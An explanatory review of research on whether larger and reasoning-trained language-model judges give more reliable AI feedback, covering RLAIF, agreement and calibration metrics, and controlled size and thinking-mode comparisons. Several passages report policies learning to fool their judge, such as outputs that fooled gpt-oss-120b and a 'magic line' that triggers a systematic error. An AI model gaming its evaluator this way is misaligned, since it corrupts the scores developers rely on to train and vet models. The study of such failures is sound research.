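# Do larger and reasoning-trained language models give more reliable AI feedback?

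## What AI feedback is and how a judge's reliability is measured

AI feedback is any judgement by a language model that people use to evaluate or train a language model. The model that gives the judgement is called the judge. Developers turned to judges because human raters are slow and expensive. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) estimated in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that labelling with a model costs less than a tenth as much as human labelling. Judges now rank chatbots on benchmarks, label training data, supply the reward in reinforcement learning and screen new models for dangerous behaviour. Researchers use "reliable" to mean several different things, and whether a larger judge, or one that reasons before it answers, is more reliable depends a good deal on which of them is measured.

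### From a verdict to a score, a label or a reward

For example, a judge might have to pick between two answers to the prompt "A jacket costs 80 dollars after a 20% discount, so what did it cost before?" Answer A correctly gives 100 dollars in one line. Answer B adds 20% to 80 and gets 96, but it shows the sum in tidy steps and ends with "I have double-checked this result."

On a benchmark, that verdict counts as a win for one model, and wins over many prompts add up to a score. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested this approach on 80 two-turn questions they called MT-Bench, with OpenAI's GPT-4 as the main judge.

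In training, the same verdict becomes a preference label: A beats B. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced human labels for harmlessness in this way. They showed a model a conversation, two possible replies and a written principle, and asked which reply fitted the principle better. The procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. In the standard form that Lee and colleagues describe, a judge first labels many pairs of answers. Developers then train a reward model, a network that gives a single number to an answer, until its numbers reproduce the judge's preferences. Finally they train the policy, which is the model they want to improve. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. (A policy can also stay as it is while a judge merely selects the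 best of its several answers.)

The judge can also score the policy's answers directly during training, without a separate reward model. This avoids a known weakness of the standard form, in which the reward model learns from answers written by an early version of the policy and becomes less accurate as the policy changes. Both forms work well enough that the method has spread. When Lee and colleagues asked people to compare summaries, people preferred the policy trained on AI feedback to an ordinary fine-tuned model 71% of the time. They preferred a policy trained on human feedback to the same model 73% of the time, and the difference was not statistically significant.

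Safety review is a newer use of AI judges. The AI company Anthropic released Petri, a toolbox in which one model plays out test scenarios with a new model and a judge then scores the transcripts for misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Errors matter more here than in benchmarking, because a wrong verdict can hide a fault from the people who decide whether to release the model.

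### Choosing between answers and scoring them

A judge can pick the better of two answers, which is called pairwise choice, or give one answer at a time a numeric score, which is called pointwise scoring. The prompts can be simple. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), the pointwise prompt asks for a single integer from 0 to 100 that considers helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness, and the pairwise protocol allows A, B or a tie.

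Many researchers use the probabilities a judge assigns to each possible answer instead of the answer it writes. Lee and colleagues took the probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2" as the judge's preference, ran every pair again in the reverse order, and averaged the two results. The jacket pair might then get 0.7 for A, which is more informative than "A" alone. For pointwise scores, they weighted each possible score by its probability, so a judge that puts 60% on an 8 and 40% on a 7 returns 7.6.

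The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of competitors, so scoring each competitor separately takes less work than pairwise choice, but scores are coarser. *PersEvalBench* (2026), a test of whether judges can tell when an answer makes appropriate use of what is known about the user, ran both formats on the same 403 pairs with five judges. Pairwise choice was right 89.0% of the time. Scores from 1 to 5 put the right answer ahead in only 63.0% of pairs, mostly because the two answers tied in another 35.9%. The worse answer scored higher in only about 1%.

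Pairwise choice has the opposite problem, because it forces a judge to pick a winner even when the answers barely differ. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), researchers added distracting features that judges like to the answers, and about 35% of pairwise preferences flipped, compared with 9% for absolute scores. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) tested two small OpenAI judges on pairs of similarly good answers. The judges regularly picked winners even though their own average scores for the two answers differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10. A judge's accuracy in one format is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy in the other.

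### Size, reasoning and post-training

The differences between judges that matter most here are parameter count, whether the judge writes out reasoning before its verdict, and post-training. Parameter count is the number of adjustable weights in the network, and is what people usually mean by a model's size. Post-training is any training after the model has learned to predict text. A base model has had none. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further to follow instructions, usually with demonstrations and preference data. A reasoning-trained model has learned, usually through reinforcement learning, to write long reasoning before it answers. Some models have a thinking mode that lets the user switch this reasoning on or off without changing the weights.

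A new flagship model typically differs from its predecessor in all three factors at once, and in its training data too. For closed models, the developer often does not publish the parameter count. So if this year's model is a better judge than last year's, the comparison cannot show why. This problem has existed since AI feedback began. When Bai and colleagues added step-by-step reasoning to their labelling, they changed two of the three factors together, because they also replaced the base model with one trained with human feedback, which wrote better reasoning.

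Better-controlled comparisons stay within one model family. Lee and colleagues compared labellers of several sizes from Google's PaLM 2 family. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, which have a thinking mode, so size and reasoning could vary separately. The separation was slightly imperfect because the smallest model often skipped its reasoning when the mode was on. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared an unusually wide range of models, with 21 judges from nine providers, but they suppressed built-in reasoning wherever they could, so their results cannot show what reasoning adds.

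### What stands in for the truth

Researchers generally have no direct way to know which answer is better, so they check a judge's verdicts against one of three substitutes for the right verdict.

The oldest way to measure a judge's reliability is to compare its verdicts with human preferences. On MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched human experts in 85% of cases where neither declared a tie, while the experts matched each other in 81%. This is good evidence that a judge predicts what people like, but weaker evidence that it is correct. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) points out that on hard questions raters may favour the answer that is longer or sounds plausible. A hurried rater could easily prefer the 96-dollar answer, and a judge that correctly rejected it would then be marked wrong. In the MT-Bench study, when experts who had disagreed with GPT-4 read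 its judgement, they called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own vote in 34%. Either the experts had made mistakes or GPT-4's explanations were persuasive, and we can't tell which from these figures.

A judge can also be tested on questions with known correct answers, which avoids relying on a rater. Tan and colleagues took questions with answer keys in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, sampled several answers to each from GPT-4o, and kept the questions where some answers were right and some wrong. That gave 350 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer in much the same style, since a single model wrote both. They ran every pair in both orders and counted a contradictory verdict as an error. This method works only for questions that have an answer key, so it can't test how well a judge assesses tone, tact or the quality of an essay.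 It also usually checks the final answer and not the reasoning. Pairs that come from GPT-4o may be unusually hard for GPT-4o itself to judge. Automatic checkers also make mistakes. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, cite an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the key.

The third substitute is a stronger model's verdict. Liu and colleagues treated the verdicts of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, as the truth. They used this reference judge to label the training data for smaller judges, and later to grade the policies that those judges had trained. This keeps the standard the same throughout and provides new verdicts on any answer a policy produces, which neither human votes nor answer keys can offer at that scale. But the design measures only agreement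 with the reference judge. In their experiments, some policies earned high marks from gpt-oss-120b by learning to produce outputs that fooled it.

A judge's rank can depend heavily on whether its verdicts are checked against human labels or against correct answers. Of the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues compared, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench, which uses human labels, and twentieth on JudgeBench, which labels responses by correctness.

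### Agreement, consistency and calibration

Raw agreement is the share of verdicts that match the label. Its weakness is that guessing also produces matches. Random guessing matches 50% of the time with two equally common labels, and about 33% of the time when ties are a third option. In the first-turn results of Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4's agreement with people drops from 85% to 66% when ties are counted.

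Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p* is the observed agreement and *c* the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. Suppose the judge and the human raters each choose A half the time and B half the time. By chance, they would both choose A in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of cases and both choose B in another 25%, so *c* is 0.5. An observed agreement of 85% then gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.70. The same 85% gives a much lower kappa when the labels are lopsided. If both sides choose A 90% of the time, *c* is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, and kappa falls to about 0.17.

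A published kappa may not cover the same items as the agreement rate reported with it. Norman and colleagues write that 85% agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48, and they attribute the gap to chance. Chance can't explain all of it, because 85% agreement on three equally likely labels would give a kappa of 0.78. Their agreement figure leaves out the items that people called ties, whereas the kappa seems to include them. If chance agreement is one third, a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to about 65% agreement, close to the 66% that GPT-4 reached in 2023 with ties counted.

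When a judge marks single answers as correct or incorrect, its overall accuracy doesn't show how often it makes each kind of error. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers it passes, and specificity is the share of wrong answers it fails. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates both on a sample that humans have also labelled and uses them to correct the benchmark score. If a judge passes 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, a model that is right half the time will appear to be right 55% of the time, and the two rates can be used to recover the true 50%. The correction works only if the judge's rates on the sample are the same as on the answers being tested.

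Some measures need no truth at all. The flip rate under swapped order is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the two answers trade places. Test-retest reliability is a judge's agreement with itself when it gets exactly the same input again. (The term "flip rate" has a second meaning in Yagubyan's study, namely the share of repeated verdicts that depart from the majority. It averaged 13.6% over 29 tasks. The order of the answers varied at random between repeats, so that figure probably mixes the two effects.)

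A judge is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are right. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes as the expected difference between confidence and accuracy. To calculate it, one groups the verdicts into bands by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, weighting each band by its number of verdicts. If a judge gives 100 verdicts at 90% confidence and 70 are right, the error is 20 percentage points. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) applied this and four related measures to 14 judges. Good calibration lets a cheap judge handle the clear cases and send the doubtful ones to a better judge or a person, as *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) explains, whereas an overconfident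 judge sends too few.

### Noise and systematic error

Suppose two judges are each right on 90% of the pairs in a balanced test set, which gives both a kappa of 0.80. The first judge errs at random, with the same 10% chance of a wrong verdict on every pair. The second errs only when the worse answer contains a line such as "I have double-checked this result", which is true of 10% of the pairs, and it always picks the worse answer in those cases.

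Repeated voting reduces the first judge's errors but not the second's. If the first judge votes three times on each pair and its errors are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. With eleven votes, it is wrong about 0.03% of the time. The second judge is wrong on 10% of pairs however many times it votes, yet it would get a perfect score for test-retest reliability because it never changes a verdict. Real judges come close to this. In tests by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.992 on MT-Bench but changed its verdict on 19% of pairs when the order of the answers was swapped.

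On a benchmark, the first judge moves every model's win rate toward 50%. A model that should win 70% of its comparisons will win 66%, but the ranking of models stays the same. With the second judge, a model that puts the magic line in every answer wins all of its comparisons against models that never use it, including the ones it should lose. The judge's accuracy on the old test set is still 90%, so the problem can't be detected from that figure.

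In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) define an error as random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, and as systematic if it also depends on the question or on other features of the answer. During training, a policy can learn to produce whatever triggers a systematic error, but it cannot learn to cause random errors, so their rate stays constant. The researchers added both kinds to an otherwise perfect checker of arithmetic answers. Moderate random noise mostly slowed learning, while accepting any wrong answer that contained a certain keyword could ruin it. The initial error rate did not predict which would happen. Gupta and Joshi surveyed 58 studies and came to a similar view, that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. Much of that evidence comes from tasks with an answer key, where researchers can at least see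 when the reward stops matching correctness.

A systematic error is often easy to fix once somebody has found it. The standard example is position bias, the tendency to prefer an answer because of its place in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues corrected for it by running each pair of answers in both orders and declaring a winner only if both verdicts agreed. This kind of fix depends on knowing which feature to vary. When an error comes from a feature nobody has thought to vary, more votes from the same judge will only repeat it.

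## How accurate larger and newer judges are on test sets

Early evidence that larger judges do better came from a test on summaries of Reddit posts. Lee and colleagues gave pairs of summaries to three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 and compared the models' choices with those of human raters. The smallest model agreed with the raters 62.7% of the time, the middle one 73.8% and the largest 78.0%. The researchers suspected that position bias explained part of the trend, since the bias was stronger in the smaller models.

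The raters agreed with each other only about 73–77% of the time on this dataset, but the 78% accuracy doesn't show that the model outperformed them, because the researchers kept only the pairs on which raters had a confident preference, and those are probably the easy ones. Google never published the parameter counts of the three models, so we know their order by size but not how much extra size it took to gain those 15 points.

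The larger model's more accurate labels improved the trained policy only slightly, if at all. People preferred the policy trained on the smallest model's labels to an ordinary fine-tuned model 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the policy trained on the largest model's labels, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). This may be because many of the small model's extra errors were random, and a reward model averages out random errors when it learns from thousands of labels.

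### Correct answers and human preferences

Newer judges look much better on some test sets and hardly better at all on others. Norman and colleagues asked each of their 21 judges for one verdict per pair. On JudgeBench, where an answer key decides which answer is right, accuracy ran from 64.5% to 96.4%. On MT-Bench, where people decide, every judge fell between 78.8% and 85.1%. Some of the judges:

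| Judge | Released | JudgeBench | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 66.7% | 83.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 75.1% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 81.2% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 69.6% | 78.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 66.4% | 84.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | April 2025 | 64.5% | 81.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 83.1% | 83.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 95.6% | 84.8% |
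| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 96.4% | 84.9% |

OpenAI's flagship model gained almost 15 points on JudgeBench in the two years since 2024. On MT-Bench, which measures agreement with human preferences, the three versions tested score within a point of each other, so checking the judges only against human preferences would miss the improvement.

Experts agree with each other 81% of the time on MT-Bench, which limits how well any judge can match them. Suppose a share *q* of experts prefers the more popular answer in a pair. Two experts then agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)², while a judge that always picks the more popular answer agrees with a randomly chosen expert with probability *q*. If *q* is the same for every pair, 81% agreement between experts implies a *q* of about 0.89, so the best possible judge reaches about 89%. If experts are instead unanimous on some pairs and evenly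 split on the others, the best possible judge reaches only 81%. The limit is therefore between 81% and 89%, assuming each label is one expert's vote, and 18 of the 21 judges already score in that range. JudgeBench has no such limit, so a better judge can keep gaining until it gets every pair right.

Judges also disagree because they give different weight to the qualities of an answer. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, asked 21 judges, from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, to pick overall winners and to compare the answers on 87 separate attributes, such as clarity and level of detail. When two judges picked different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons, leaving out two judges with severe position bias. In one case, about home workouts, 19 judges split 8 to 11 on which answer was better. All 19 rated one answer more specific, and all 18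 that gave the same verdict in both answer orders rated the other more insightful. They disagreed about how much each quality should count, and a larger judge has no obvious advantage in settling that question because it has no correct answer.

The same data show that capability does matter for judging factual accuracy and the correctness of final answers. When judges picked different winners, they agreed on which answer was more factually accurate in only 64.2% of comparisons, and on which had the more correct final answer in 66.0%. One judge can be right and another wrong on these questions, which are the kind JudgeBench tests.

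Some differences between judges are too small to mean much. JudgeBench has 350 pairs, so an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 4 points either way, and Norman and colleagues give no confidence intervals. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are effectively tied. On MT-Bench, neighbouring judges differ by an average of 0.6 points of kappa, so a judge's exact rank there means very little. This is one reason ranks change so much between test sets. DeepSeek V3.2, for example, came third on MT-Bench and thirteenth on JudgeBench, and MiniMax M2.7 went from seventeenth to fifth.

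The table also shows that a newer or larger judge isn't always better. GPT-5.4-mini did worse on JudgeBench than GPT-4.1-mini, which is almost a year older and scored 73.8%. This may be because the researchers switched off GPT-5.4-mini's built-in reasoning, as they did for most judges that have it. Llama 3.3 70B has almost nine times as many parameters as Qwen 3 8B but was only 2 points more accurate. The open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 85.4%, but it is one of the few judges whose reasoning they didn't switch off, so its lead over Llama 3.3 70B could come from size, training or reasoning.

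JudgeBench scores from 2024 should be compared with later ones carefully, because the scoring has changed. Tan and colleagues counted a pair as correct only if the judge gave the right verdict with the answers in both orders. Random guessing would score 25% under that rule, so GPT-4o's 50.9% with a plain prompt was well above chance, although they described it as no better than random guessing. A more elaborate prompt raised the score to 56.6%. In the 2026 study, which used one verdict per pair and a different prompt, the same model scored 66.7%. Part of that difference is expected, because a judge that contradicts itself when the order changes still has an even chance of being right when it sees only one order. Comparing GPT-4o's 56.6% from 2024 with Gemini 3.1 Pro's 96.4% from 2026 would overstate the progress by about 10 points.

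### Ties and the low kappa on MT-Bench

Norman and colleagues put more weight on what they call kappa deflation, the amount by which raw agreement exceeds Cohen's kappa. On MT-Bench, it is between 34 and 41 points for every judge. Most of this gap seems to come from ties in the human judgments, which are included when calculating kappa but not raw agreement.

Suppose people call a quarter of the items ties, and a judge never calls a tie but picks the right winner on 85% of the other items. Its raw agreement is 85% with ties excluded and 0.75 × 0.85 = 64% over all items. Chance agreement over all items is 37.5%, so kappa is 0.42. A judge that correctly labelled a few of the ties would have a slightly higher kappa, about the same as the 21 judges have.

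The other two test sets support this reading, because neither has pairs that humans rated as ties. On JudgeBench, correcting for chance with two balanced labels turns GPT-4o's 66.7% accuracy into a kappa of 0.33, close to the reported 0.31. On RewardBench, a set of 2,981 pairs of one preferred and one rejected answer, the same correction turns GPT-5.4's 94.0% into 0.88, which matches the reported kappa. The largest difference on JudgeBench is for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a reported kappa of 0.84 instead of the expected 0.93, but this is much smaller than the gap on MT-Bench.

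The low kappa shows that judges tend to name a winner where people see a tie. This flaw matters to a developer who wants to know whether two models are equally good. But the low kappa is weak evidence that judges are bad at picking the better answer when people agree that one is better.

### Size within one model family

Even comparisons within one model family don't perfectly isolate the effect of size, because developers sometimes train the smaller models on the outputs of the larger ones.

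Salinas, Swelam and Hutter (2025), in *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost*, ran six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with the same prompt on comparisons people made between chatbots' answers. Ties counted as a third option, so guessing would score about 33%. Agreement with people's choices rose from 36% for the 0.5-billion-parameter model to 45% at 7 billion, 48% at 32 billion and 50% at 72 billion. With 6,500 comparisons, even the scores of the two largest models were statistically distinguishable. But none of the judges below 7 billion parameters beat a rule that always picks the longer answer.

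They also had each judge rank 26 chatbots and compared the ranking with one based on human votes, using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. The 3-billion-parameter judge agreed with people on only 42% of single comparisons, yet its ranking had a correlation of 0.82 with the human one. The small judge's errors may have been noise that averaged out, but a preference for longer answers could also explain the result, because the length rule did at least as well as the small judges on this measure too. If better chatbots also tend to write longer answers, a judge that prefers longer answers can rank them correctly for the wrong reason, and it will rank a weak chatbot too high if that chatbot writes long answers.

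Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested four sizes of the newer Qwen3 family on four test sets. The results depended heavily on the test set:

| Test set | What the judge does | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | Spots which answer follows the instruction, often against a tempting alternative | 46.3% | 67.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | Predicts which chatbot answer people chose | 62.5% | 68.8% |
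| PandaLM | Predicts human choices over a broad range of tasks | 77.9% | 76.9% |
| Judge's Verdict | Grades technical answers on a three-level scale | 59.5% | 53.0% |

Increasing model size helped most clearly on LLMBar. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, did no better than chance, and most of the gain came from moving to 4 billion parameters, where accuracy reached 61.7%. When the researchers compared each size with the next one up and corrected for the number of tests, only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters was statistically significant, on both LLMBar and Chatbot Arena.

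Size may still help beyond 4 billion parameters. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 6 points higher on LLMBar than the 4-billion-parameter model, but that gain is spread over two steps in size, and 419 pairs are too few to detect a 3-point step reliably. The researchers did not test these two models against each other directly.

The flat result on PandaLM is harder to explain. The human ceiling can't be the reason, as it probably is on MT-Bench. Yang and colleagues estimated that human annotators reach a kappa of 0.92 with each other on PandaLM, while the best judge reached 0.75. That judge, MiniMax-M2.7, was right 85.7% of the time, which is 9 points better than the largest Qwen3. There was room to improve, and making Qwen3 nearly twenty times larger didn't use any of it. (The drop on Judge's Verdict may be chance, since that set has only 200 items.)

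Yang and colleagues also compared four successive releases of the MiniMax model, from M2 to M2.7, on the three sets of paired answers. Consecutive releases differed by at most 2.2 points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. MiniMax aimed these releases at agent work, and any improvement there did not visibly carry over to judging. As with the OpenAI models on MT-Bench, a later release date is poor evidence that a model judges better for a given purpose.

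On harder questions, accuracy keeps improving up to much larger sizes. Tan and colleagues ran the three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 on JudgeBench. The model with 8 billion parameters judged 40.9% of pairs correctly in both orders, compared with 52.3% for the 70-billion model and 56.9% for the 405-billion model. Together with the Qwen results, this suggests that how far extra size helps depends on how hard the questions are. A small judge can learn to imitate a typical rater's preferences fairly well, but it can't easily tell which of two similar solutions to a competition problem contains the mistake.

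Fine-tuning a judge on labels from a particular set of raters can improve its agreement with them as much as using a larger model. Cao and colleagues tested three Qwen3.5 judges on a mixture of 17 datasets, and accuracy rose from 63.8% at 4 billion parameters to 66.7% at 9 billion and 70.8% at 27 billion. They then fine-tuned the smallest judge on labels from the same datasets, and its accuracy rose to 72.9%, higher than that of the largest judge, which they had not fine-tuned.

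Giving new weights to the judges' attribute judgements, without changing the models, raised average accuracy across all 21 judges from 66.5% to 72.0%. Some of that gain came from a single dataset in which style reveals the label, and without it the average gain was 4 points. The attribute judgements already captured the relevant differences between the answers, but the judges did not weight those differences as the labellers did. Labellers' priorities vary a lot between datasets. Longer answers tended to win in one dataset and lose in another, so a judge that learns one dataset's labels may become less accurate on the next.

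Specialised training also seems to help with correctness, though the evidence is less clear. Tan and colleagues found that a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B got 62.3% on JudgeBench, against 40.9% for the ordinary model with a prompt. The comparison favours the reward model because it scores each answer on its own, so its verdict can't change with the order of the answers, and guessing would get 50% rather than the prompted model's 25%. Reward models of different sizes also scored within about 5 points of each other, and the researchers concluded that training data quality mattered more than size.

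### Judging and solving

Larger judges most plausibly do better on JudgeBench because they can answer more of the questions themselves. In the discounted jacket example, a judge that can work out the original price only has to check which answer gives 100 dollars. A judge that can't has to go by how the answers look, which favours the wrong one.

Tan and colleagues had four models answer the JudgeBench questions themselves, then compared their accuracy at solving and judging. Three of the models did about equally well at both, even though one of the two answers shown to a judge is always correct. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the questions and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.6% and 64.3%, and Llama 3.1 405B scored 57.7% and 56.9%. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro showed a clear gap, with 40.3% for solving and 47.1% for judging.

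Within individual subjects, the models' skill at judging matches their skill at solving less closely. All four models were better at judging mathematics than at doing it, but worse at judging code than at writing it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, solved 88.1% of the programming problems but judged only 64.3% of the pairs correctly. Perhaps a mistake in a written calculation is easy to see, whereas a program can look fine and fail on one unusual input. I would not rely much on the exact gaps, because the test has only 42 coding pairs and scores solving and judging by different rules.

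A stronger test compares questions that the same judge can and can't answer. Krumdick and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, wrote 160 questions about business and finance, added MT-Bench questions, and had people mark 1,200 model answers as correct or incorrect. Five judges then chose the more correct of two answers. They did this with no reference answer in the prompt, with a reference answer that the judge had written itself, and with one that a person had written or corrected. Three of the judges show the pattern, measured by Cohen's kappa with the human labels:

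| Judge | Could it answer the question? | No reference | Its own answer | Human answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Yes | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | No | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.52 |

Without a reference, GPT-4o and Llama were much worse at grading the questions they could not answer. For GPT-4o, this mostly seems to reflect the lack of a correct answer to compare against, rather than those questions being harder for any judge to grade. With a correct answer in the prompt (last column), its kappa on the questions it had failed rose from 0.28 to 0.80, nearly as high as on the others. The samples are small, but the increase is far larger than the margin of error on the 0.28, which is 0.15 either way.

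Without a reference, Qwen 2.5 7B judged equally badly whether or not it could answer the question. When it was given its own correct answer as a reference, its kappa rose from 0.12 to 0.45. Being able to solve a problem evidently doesn't help a small judge unless it solves the problem before giving its verdict. Even with a human answer, it stayed well below the larger judges, so size also improves a judge's ability to compare a response with a reference. Still, its overall kappa with human references was 0.56, against 0.47 for GPT-4o without any, so a correct reference helped at least as much as moving from a small model to one of the leading models of the time.

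Judges do worse with a wrong reference than with none. In another test, Krumdick and colleagues used only questions that GPT-4o could answer and varied the reference. Overall kappa was 0.69 with human references and 0.61 with GPT-4o answers that people had checked, a difference that was not statistically significant. It was 0.46 with no reference and 0.50 with a reference from an unrelated question. It fell to 0.21 with references that people had edited to contain a mistake, mostly because judges marked correct answers as wrong.

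The prompt told the judges that the reference was always correct, so the results partly measure whether they follow instructions. In one case, the reference had swapped the definitions of annuities and individual retirement accounts, and GPT-4o identified the error and marked the correct answer as correct despite the instruction. The researchers saw this several times with GPT-4o and never with the other judges.

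Letting the judge write its own answer key, a common shortcut, raised GPT-4o's overall kappa from 0.47 to 0.64. A developer who looked only at the overall figure would adopt it, but the gain came entirely from questions GPT-4o could already answer. On questions it couldn't answer, its kappa halved because it compared each answer with its own mistaken one. This error is systematic, so a policy would be rewarded for making the same mistakes as the judge.

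### Leaked questions and answers from older models

Test scores can also rise because a judge's training data included the questions. Tan and colleagues suspected this of RewardBench, where the best models reached 97% on the mathematics and coding items. Some of those items come from datasets that developers widely use to train reward models. For JudgeBench, they drew many questions from collections that add new problems regularly, so that models were less likely to have trained on them. But JudgeBench appeared in October 2024, and most of the judges in the 2026 comparison came out later, so they may have trained on its questions.

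Because solving and judging are linked, leaked exam questions can raise a judge's score even if its developer never trained it on the JudgeBench pairs. A judge that has memorized the answer to a question from its training data can use it much as if the prompt had included a reference answer. This doesn't show that leaks explain the rise from 67% to 96%, since newer models are also much better at unpublished problems. Separating the two causes would require new questions, which JudgeBench doesn't have.

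JudgeBench is also limited by the age of its answers. Every pair in the main set comes from GPT-4o, so a judge released in 2026 is tested on mistakes made by a model from 2024. Tan and colleagues built a second set of 270 pairs from the answers of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was the stronger model at these tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 64.3% of GPT-4o's pairs correctly, but only 44.8% of its own. GPT-4o's accuracy fell less, from 56.6% on its own pairs to 53.9% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, which suggests that the new pairs were somewhat harder in general and much harder for the model that wrote the answers.

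Developers who use a judge to train or check a new model usually work in conditions closer to this second test. The answers come from a model about as capable as the judge, and the remaining mistakes are often ones the judge would also make. The 96% accuracy on GPT-4o's mistakes is good evidence that current judges can supervise models of GPT-4o's level, but their accuracy on answers from models of their own generation has to be measured separately.

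## What reasoning before the verdict adds

The small judge in *No Free Labels* graded much better with its own correct solution in the prompt. A judge that writes out its reasoning before the verdict can get the same benefit by solving the problem first and then checking which answer matches. If this is the main way reasoning helps, it should help more on questions that have to be worked out step by step than on questions of taste or fact. The evidence mostly fits that prediction.

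### The same model with thinking on and off

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested three small Qwen3 models on RewardBench with thinking mode off and then on, keeping the weights and prompt the same. Each model judged every pair in both orders, so guessing or always picking the first answer would score 50%.

| Judge | Thinking | Ordinary chat | Hard chat | Safety | Maths and code |
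|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | Off | 64.0% | 44.5% | 47.8% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | On | 83.0% | 46.6% | 48.1% | 70.3% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Off | 86.5% | 46.6% | 71.6% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | On | 93.0% | 60.1% | 71.7% | 86.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | Off | 95.1% | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | On | 96.1% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% |

Thinking added about 19 to 21 points on mathematics and code for judges of every size. On the hard chat pairs, where the worse answer is often the more tempting one, the gain depended on size, with 19 points for the largest judge, 14 for the middle one and only 2 for the smallest. With thinking on, the 0.6-billion-parameter judge still scored slightly below 50% on hard chat and safety, but the shortfall is within the margin of error, so it was probably performing at chance.

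On some questions, thinking can make up for a judge's smaller size. The 1.7-billion-parameter judge with thinking scored almost 10 points higher on mathematics and code than the 4-billion-parameter judge without it. The two tied on hard chat, but the smaller judge scored more than 12 points lower on safety.

Jayarao and colleagues also tried other ways to improve a judge that doesn't reason before its verdict. Pooling three verdicts from the 4-billion-parameter judge raised its average accuracy across the four categories by only 0.9 points and took three times the compute. Reasoning raised it by 10.5 points and took about 1.5 to 2.5 times the compute. Pooling would have removed a good share of the judge's errors if most of them had been random, but the judge kept making the same mistakes. Reasoning removed about half of them. This is the best evidence I know of that reasoning corrects errors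 that pooling verdicts can't.

Adding seven solved examples to the prompt raised the average by 4.5 points but took about eight times the compute. Giving the judge an answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet helped more, but it only brought the judge to 85.7% on mathematics and code, compared with 96.1% when the judge did its own thinking. Thinking also helped on a multilingual version of the benchmark, where it raised the average score from 75.6 to 84.5.

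### Where there is something to check

*Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison on JudgeBench, RewardBench and its successor RewardBench 2, using Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters. The gains were again largest in mathematics and coding. On safety and knowledge questions, thinking helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy. The prompt asked for a short explanation even with thinking off, so the experiment does not compare long reasoning with a verdict given without explanation.

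When they read individual cases, they found three patterns. Thinking helped when the judge had to verify something, such as the steps of a calculation. It was redundant when the better answer was obvious, and on short factual questions the judge usually gave the same verdict with or without thinking. It did harm when the judge brought in irrelevant considerations. For example, a judge comparing the two jacket answers might also look for an explanation of how discounts work, and end up choosing the longer, wrong answer.

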